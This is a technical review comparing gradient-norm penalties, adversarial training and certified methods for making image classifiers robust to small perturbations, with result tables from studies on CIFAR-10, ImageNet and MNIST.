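Early experiments with gradient penalties gave conflicting results. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues found penalties and adversarial training almost interchangeable, but only for perturbations of about 1.3/255. At about 8/255, Yang and colleagues' gradient-penalised CIFAR-10 network had less than half the robust accuracy of their adversarially trained one. Finlay and Oberman acknowledged in 2019 that penalties had not yet been competitive with multi-step adversarial training.

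They tried to close the gap with their finite-difference penalty on the squared ℓ1 norm of the gradient. The table shows their CIFAR-10 results for a 34-layer ReLU network under ℓ∞ attacks, where λ is the weight of the penalty. An image counts as robust only if it withstood all four attacks.

| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack at 2/255 | Under attack at 8/255 | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
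| Ordinary | 95.6% | 29.2% | 1.1% | 2.1 h |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 0.1 | 93.6% | 75.1% | 29.6% | 5.2 h |
| Gradient penalty, λ = 1 | 91.0% | 81.5% | 41.3% | 5.2 h |
| Adversarial training at 2/255 | 93.8% | 83.2% | 46.1% | 10.8 h |
| Adversarial training at 8/255 | 83.7% | 77.1% | 54.0% | 12.1 h |

Finlay and Oberman describe adversarial training as slightly more robust, by about 5%. That matches the accuracy gap at 8/255 between the network trained with the stronger penalty and the one adversarially trained at 2/255. The gap is 12.7 percentage points when the comparison is with the network adversarially trained at the larger radius. The network adversarially trained at 2/255 also scored higher than the stronger-penalty network on all three accuracy measures, so the penalty's only advantage over it was shorter training time.

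In one reported comparison, a penalised network resisted ℓ2 attacks better than an adversarially trained one. The smallest successful perturbation had an average length of 0.81 for the penalised network and 0.74 for the adversarially trained one. But this comparison favours the penalty, because the adversarially trained network was trained against ℓ∞ attacks. The penalised network also misclassified 20.3% of clean images, compared with 16.3% for the other network.

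The ImageNet results include no adversarially trained network for comparison because training one took too long. The network trained with the stronger ℓ2 penalty had the correct label among its top five answers for 89.7% of clean images, but for only 47.2% under ℓ∞ attacks at 2/255 and 4.1% at 8/255.

### A gradient penalty on ImageNet

Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024), in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients*, obtained a much better result. They started by observing that adversarially trained networks have small input gradients. For one ImageNet transformer, the average ℓ1 norm was 3,892 after ordinary training and 37 after adversarial training. In the adversarially trained network, the norm averaged 11 on images that resisted a PGD attack and 76 on images that did not.

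They then tested whether making the gradient small would be enough. They took a Swin transformer, which computes attention within small windows of the image, already trained on ImageNet, and trained it for another 100 passes through the data with the loss

0.8 · loss(x) + 1.2 · ε‖g‖₁

where ε = 4/255 and g is the gradient with respect to the pixel values. The linear approximation of the worst-case loss gives both terms the same weight, so this penalty is 1.5 times as strong as the approximation suggests. Training never used a perturbed image.

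For comparison, they trained the same network on adversarial examples generated with three PGD steps (PGD-3) at 4/255, following the best published recipe at the time. The table shows accuracy under AutoAttack for ℓ∞ perturbations.

| Training | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Time per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.75 s |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78% | 72.04% | 66.20% | 51.58% | 1.85 s |
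| PGD-3 adversarial training | 77.20% | 72.46% | 67.38% | 56.12% | 2.94 s |

At a radius of 4/255, the penalty reached 92% of adversarial training's robust accuracy in 63% of the time per batch, with slightly higher clean accuracy. The gap in robust accuracy is smaller at smaller radii, but Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues point out that it might have been wider there if the adversarial training had also used a smaller radius. A stronger penalty raised robust accuracy at 4/255 to 52.48% and lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. It required 30 more passes through the data, which brought total training time to about 82% of adversarial training's.

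The time the penalty saves depends on the number of attack steps. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues count two passes through the network for ordinary training, five for the penalty and eight for PGD-3. Each attack step adds two passes, so adversarial training with K steps takes 2K + 2. Ten steps would take 22 passes, more than four times as many as the penalty. One-step training would take only four, but in their experiments it collapsed, even with a random start, while training with the penalty did not. After 57 epochs, the one-step network classified 52% of images correctly under FGSM and 9.8% under 100 steps of PGD.

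### The gap at larger radii

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also ran a 100-step PGD attack at radii up to 32/255. The accuracy gap between the penalty and adversarial training widened as the radius grew but stayed below ten points. This is less reassuring at the largest radii, where both accuracies approach zero and even a small gap can be a large share of the remaining accuracy.

Their measurements suggest that the gap widens because the loss and its curvature rise faster in the penalised network than in the adversarially trained one as the image moves in the direction of an attack. The gradient grows in both. On clean images, the two networks have almost the same gradient and curvature. The average ℓ2 norm of the input gradient is 0.31 for both, and the average largest curvature of the loss is 0.79 for the penalised network and 0.75 for the adversarially trained one. Ordinary training gives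 a gradient norm of 28.7 and a curvature of about a million.

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues suggest that the penalised network may have overfitted to clean images. This is plausible because the penalty acts only at those images, while PGD training also uses points further away. For the same reason, measuring gradients and curvature on clean images could not have shown which of the two networks was more robust.

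### Why the activation function matters

This penalty has much the same form as earlier ones, and Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues attribute its better result to the transformer's smooth activation function. They tested this on ResNet-50, an ordinary convolutional network, by replacing its ReLU activations with GeLU or SiLU, two smooth functions of similar shape. The replacement initially reduced accuracy to zero, so they briefly retrained all the networks, including the unchanged ReLU network. They then trained each one for 50 passes with either a gradient penalty or PGD-3.

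| Activation | Penalty: clean | Penalty: AutoAttack at 4/255 | PGD-3: clean | PGD-3: AutoAttack at 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 16.94% | 6.82% | 59.46% | 31.60% |
| GeLU | 60.34% | 30.00% | 59.34% | 32.64% |
| SiLU | 61.84% | 30.58% | 60.58% | 33.40% |

Replacing ReLU with GeLU gained 23 points of robust accuracy with the penalty but only one point with adversarial training.

Their explanation resembles Etmann's earlier warning that the derivatives of a penalty contain no information about ReLU units that are about to switch. GeLU's slope changes gradually, from 0.508 at an incoming value of 0.01 to 0.492 at −0.01, so its derivative shows which weight changes would reduce the penalty.

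The ReLU network's clean accuracy of only 16.94% shows that training itself failed with the penalty. Even with smooth activations, performance collapsed unless training used an adaptive optimiser such as Adam and a small initial learning rate, because the gradient norm changes drastically early in training.

However, smooth activations are not always necessary. Finlay and Oberman's ReLU network reached 41.3% at 8/255 on CIFAR-10. Their finite difference may have helped, because it compares the loss at two points and so can reflect the effect of a unit that switches on or off between them. The two experiments differ in too many other ways to test this idea.

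### Does gradient masking explain the result?

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues ran several checks for masking on the penalised transformer:

- A 100-step PGD attack on the cross-entropy loss reduced accuracy to 54%, close to the 51.58% under AutoAttack.
- Doubling the number of steps in AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks broke only another 0.02% of images, and adding further attacks to the ensemble broke another 0.08%.
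- Adversarial examples made for the adversarially trained transformer left the penalised one with 63.59% accuracy, so they were weaker than direct attacks, as expected without masking.
- Accuracy fell smoothly to zero as the radius grew.

These are good results, and they cover most of the signs of masking that Athalye and colleagues list.

### Limits and later evidence

The main comparison used one dataset, one ℓ∞ radius and a pre-trained network. A smaller experiment on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 found a similar gap: accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.60% with the penalty and 42.05% with adversarial training. But the adversarially trained network may have been a weak baseline. It classified only 69.8% of clean images correctly, compared with 83.7% for Finlay and Oberman's. The results table also labels it as trained at 4/255, half the test radius.

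Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues also tried to make a network robust by changing only the direction of its gradients. Robust networks have their largest gradients along the edges of objects, so the researchers trained a transformer to align the gradients of its class logits with an edge map of the image, without penalising the size of the gradients. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255. They conclude that this alignment causes robustness, but the training may also have made the gradients smaller, which would be a simpler explanation for the robustness.

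Two later papers report that related penalties match or beat adversarial training in some tests, but neither repeats the ImageNet experiment. *DeepDefense* (Lin, Yeap and Kiringa, 2025) penalises the angle between a layer's values and the gradient of the loss with respect to those values. Under a strong version of the PGD attack, it reports accuracy up to 15.2% higher than with adversarial training on a small CIFAR-10 network.

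This is weak evidence. Lin and colleagues attacked only images that all the compared networks classified correctly, so their figures leave out any loss of clean accuracy. Their theory also has a gap. If the input gradient is parallel to the image, perturbations at right angles to the image have no first-order effect on the loss, but an ℓ2 attacker can still move along the gradient and raise the loss by about ε‖g‖₂, whatever the gradient's direction. The alignment also generalised poorly. With the penalty on the first layer alone, the average cosine between the gradient and the image was 0.94 on training images and 0.47 on test images.

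Johnson and Rim (2026), in *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions*, use no input gradients. Their method relies on the fact that applying ReLU to a vector z is the same as multiplying it by I − vvᵀ, where v is a unit vector that depends on z. For z = (3, −4), for example, v is (0, 1) and the product is (3, 0). Each hidden layer has one such vector. Multiplying it by the transposed weight matrices of the layers below gives a direction in input space, and training penalises the network's response along these directions.

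On MNIST, removing these few directions from adversarial perturbations cut their success rate from 28.0% to 9.2%, while removing the same number of random directions cut it only to 25.4%. The method takes about as much computation as 2.8 PGD steps. It matched 40-step adversarial training for perturbations up to 1.2% of the image's ℓ2 length and three-step training up to 2%, but fell behind on larger perturbations. An MNIST image typically has a length of about 9, so 2% is a radius of roughly 0.2. Johnson and Rim attribute the decline to their expansion describing the network only near the image, a limitation it shares with other local penalties. They make no claim about larger images.

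### Adversarial training as a penalty on the Jacobian

A one-step attack corresponds to a gradient penalty to first order. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann (2019), in *Adversarial Training is a Form of Data-dependent Operator Norm Regularization*, proved a related result for attacks with many steps. Their attacker tries to change the logits as much as possible, so it maximises ‖z(x + δ) − z(x)‖_q over perturbations δ with an ℓp norm of at most ε. Near the image, the change in the logits is Jδ, where J is the Jacobian. The largest change is therefore ε times the operator norm

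‖J‖_{p,q} = max over ‖v‖_p = 1 of ‖Jv‖_q

Adding the attacker's logit change to the loss penalises the operator norm of the Jacobian J at each training image. For p = q = 2, this is the spectral norm of J.

In the ℓ2 case, the attack also finds this norm in the same way as power iteration. The gradient of ½‖Jδ‖₂² with respect to δ is JᵀJδ, so an attack step that replaces δ with this gradient and rescales it is one step of power iteration. Suppose J has rows (2, −1) and (0, 1), and the attack starts from δ = (1, 0). The logit change per unit of perturbation is 2.00 at the start, 2.28 after one step and 2.29 after two, which matches the spectral norm of 2.29. An ordinary PGD step keeps part of the previous perturbation, and Roth and colleagues obtain power iteration in the limit of very large steps.

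The approximation z(x + δ) ≈ z(x) + Jδ is exact for a ReLU network only if no unit switches on or off between the image and the perturbed image. When units do switch, PGD still attacks the actual network, while the operator norm describes only the linear piece at the image. This is consistent with the experiments, where penalties fall behind adversarial training as the radius grows. The theorem also does not directly cover Mądry and colleagues' method, which attacks the cross-entropy loss instead of the distance between logits.

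Roth and colleagues expect penalties on the spectral norms of the weight matrices to act mainly in parts of the input space that contain no images, whereas a penalty on the Jacobian J acts close to the training images. But the Jacobian penalty saves no computation compared with PGD training, because each power iteration needs a forward and a backward pass.

Their experiments support the connection. Adversarial perturbations lined up with the directions that J stretches most, and adversarial training reduced J's largest singular values. Both adversarial training and the spectral penalty made networks much more linear around the data than ordinary training did.

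### How far adversarial training has come

The strongest adversarially trained networks are large and use generated images. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) reached 74% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. The best earlier result on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of accuracy under AutoAttack, was 71%. Training used 300 million generated images and more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. Each training step included a ten-step attack and, by their count, took nine times as much computation as an ordinary step.

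As of 2026, Brau and colleagues still describe this as the best empirical result on CIFAR-10. In 2024, Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues measured 59.56% robust accuracy on ImageNet at 4/255 for a larger, adversarially trained Swin transformer from RobustBench.

Bartoldson and colleagues also estimated how much further this approach could go. They trained networks with 6 to 316 million parameters on 5 to 100 million generated images, using seven image generators of different quality. They then fitted the formula

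loss = A/N^a + B/D^b + E

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of images. Enlarging the network shrinks the first term, and adding images shrinks the second. E is the loss that remains however large both become, and B and E also depend on the quality of the images. With good images, the network and the dataset should grow at similar rates. Earlier work had departed from this balance, and by restoring it Bartoldson and colleagues matched the previous best result with 20% less training computation.

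The formula predicts that accuracy under attack will level off near 90%. Even with unlimited images of perfect quality, getting close to that level would take an estimated 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading processors of 2024. That is about a billion times the computation used by the best network in the study. Extrapolating this far is very uncertain, and the estimate assumes that architectures and training methods do not improve. It is still good evidence that scaling up current methods will not be enough to solve the problem.

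The limit of 90% may partly reflect the test. In a small study, Bartoldson and colleagues asked people to label images that AutoAttack had altered to fool their best network. People scored only about 90%, because the attack had changed roughly a tenth of the images so much that the original label no longer fitted. A network is marked correct on those images only if it gives a label that people would reject. The result also qualifies the earlier argument that people still recognise photographs altered within the usual radii.

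### Why these scores cannot be ranked against certified accuracy

LipNeXt's certified robust accuracy of 73.2% on CIFAR-10 is not comparable with the 74%, because it is for ℓ2 perturbations of up to 36/255 and the 74% is for ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 8/255. Converting a guarantee between the two norms weakens it too much to allow a comparison.

Even with the same norm and radius, certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, while accuracy under attack is an upper bound. On CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, for example, SortNet's certified accuracy means its robust accuracy is at least 40.4%, while AutoAttack results put the robust accuracy of Bartoldson and colleagues' network at no more than 74%. These bounds alone do not determine which network is more robust, although AutoAttack would have to miss a great many adversarial examples for the second network's robust accuracy to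 be below 40.4%.

A fair comparison would run the same attack on both networks and report certified robust accuracy separately, as Leino and colleagues did for GloRo. The networks should also have the same training data, because generated images help both approaches. Brau and colleagues report that these images have raised certified robust accuracy by up to 8%.

### Combining the approaches

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained their adversarially trained transformer for one further pass through the data, applying a gradient penalty at adversarial examples instead of clean images. Robust accuracy rose from 56.12% to 56.49%, while clean accuracy fell from 77.20% to 76.62%. For their gradient-penalised network, applying the penalty at images with Gaussian noise instead of clean images raised robust accuracy from 51.66% to 52.04%. Both gains are small enough that they could be due to chance.

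Penalties may be more useful for letting adversarial training work with attacks that need less compute. GradAlign stabilises one-step adversarial training, and Johnson and Rim note that local linearity regularisation was designed to need fewer PGD steps. These penalties require extra derivatives, which offset part of the compute saved.

Neither combination provides a proof of robustness, but randomised smoothing can add one. Finlay and Oberman considered Salman and colleagues' combination of smoothing and adversarial training very promising for ℓ2 certificates. The proof comes entirely from the smoothing, but adversarial training can enlarge the certified radius if it makes the base classifier give the same prediction on more of the noisy copies of an input. Smoothing is also related to gradient penalties, since training with small Gaussian noise has an effect similar to penalising the squared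 ℓ2 norm of the gradient. Finlay and Oberman therefore expected these two kinds of training to give similar robustness.

### What each method offers

The methods also differ in where they apply. Adversarial training needs an attack that works for the chosen threat model, and a gradient penalty needs a meaningful derivative with respect to the input. Lipschitz certificates can extend beyond images if there is a suitable distance between inputs. Brau and colleagues describe a text classifier that certifies in a single forward pass that its answer will not change under up to a certain number of insertions, deletions or substitutions. They also mention Lipschitz-bounded networks that label every pixel of a medical image.

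The training costs in the table are relative to ordinary training.

| Method | Evidence of robustness | Proof for a new input | Training cost | Cost in use | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | Highest accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks | None | About 4 times with 3 attack steps, 9 times with 10 | One forward pass | Depends on the attack and radius used in training |
| Gradient-norm penalty | Close to adversarial training at small radii | None | About 2.5 times | One forward pass | Falls behind at larger radii; can fail with ReLU |
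| 1-Lipschitz network | Certified accuracy, mostly for ℓ2 | Yes, if the constant and the code are correct | Extra work in the layers or the optimiser | One forward pass, including the certificate | Lower clean accuracy; excludes standard attention |
| Randomised smoothing | Certified accuracy for ℓ2 | Yes, with a small chance of error from sampling | Depends on how the base classifier is trained | Up to 100,000 forward passes per certificate | Slow; covers only the smoothed classifier |
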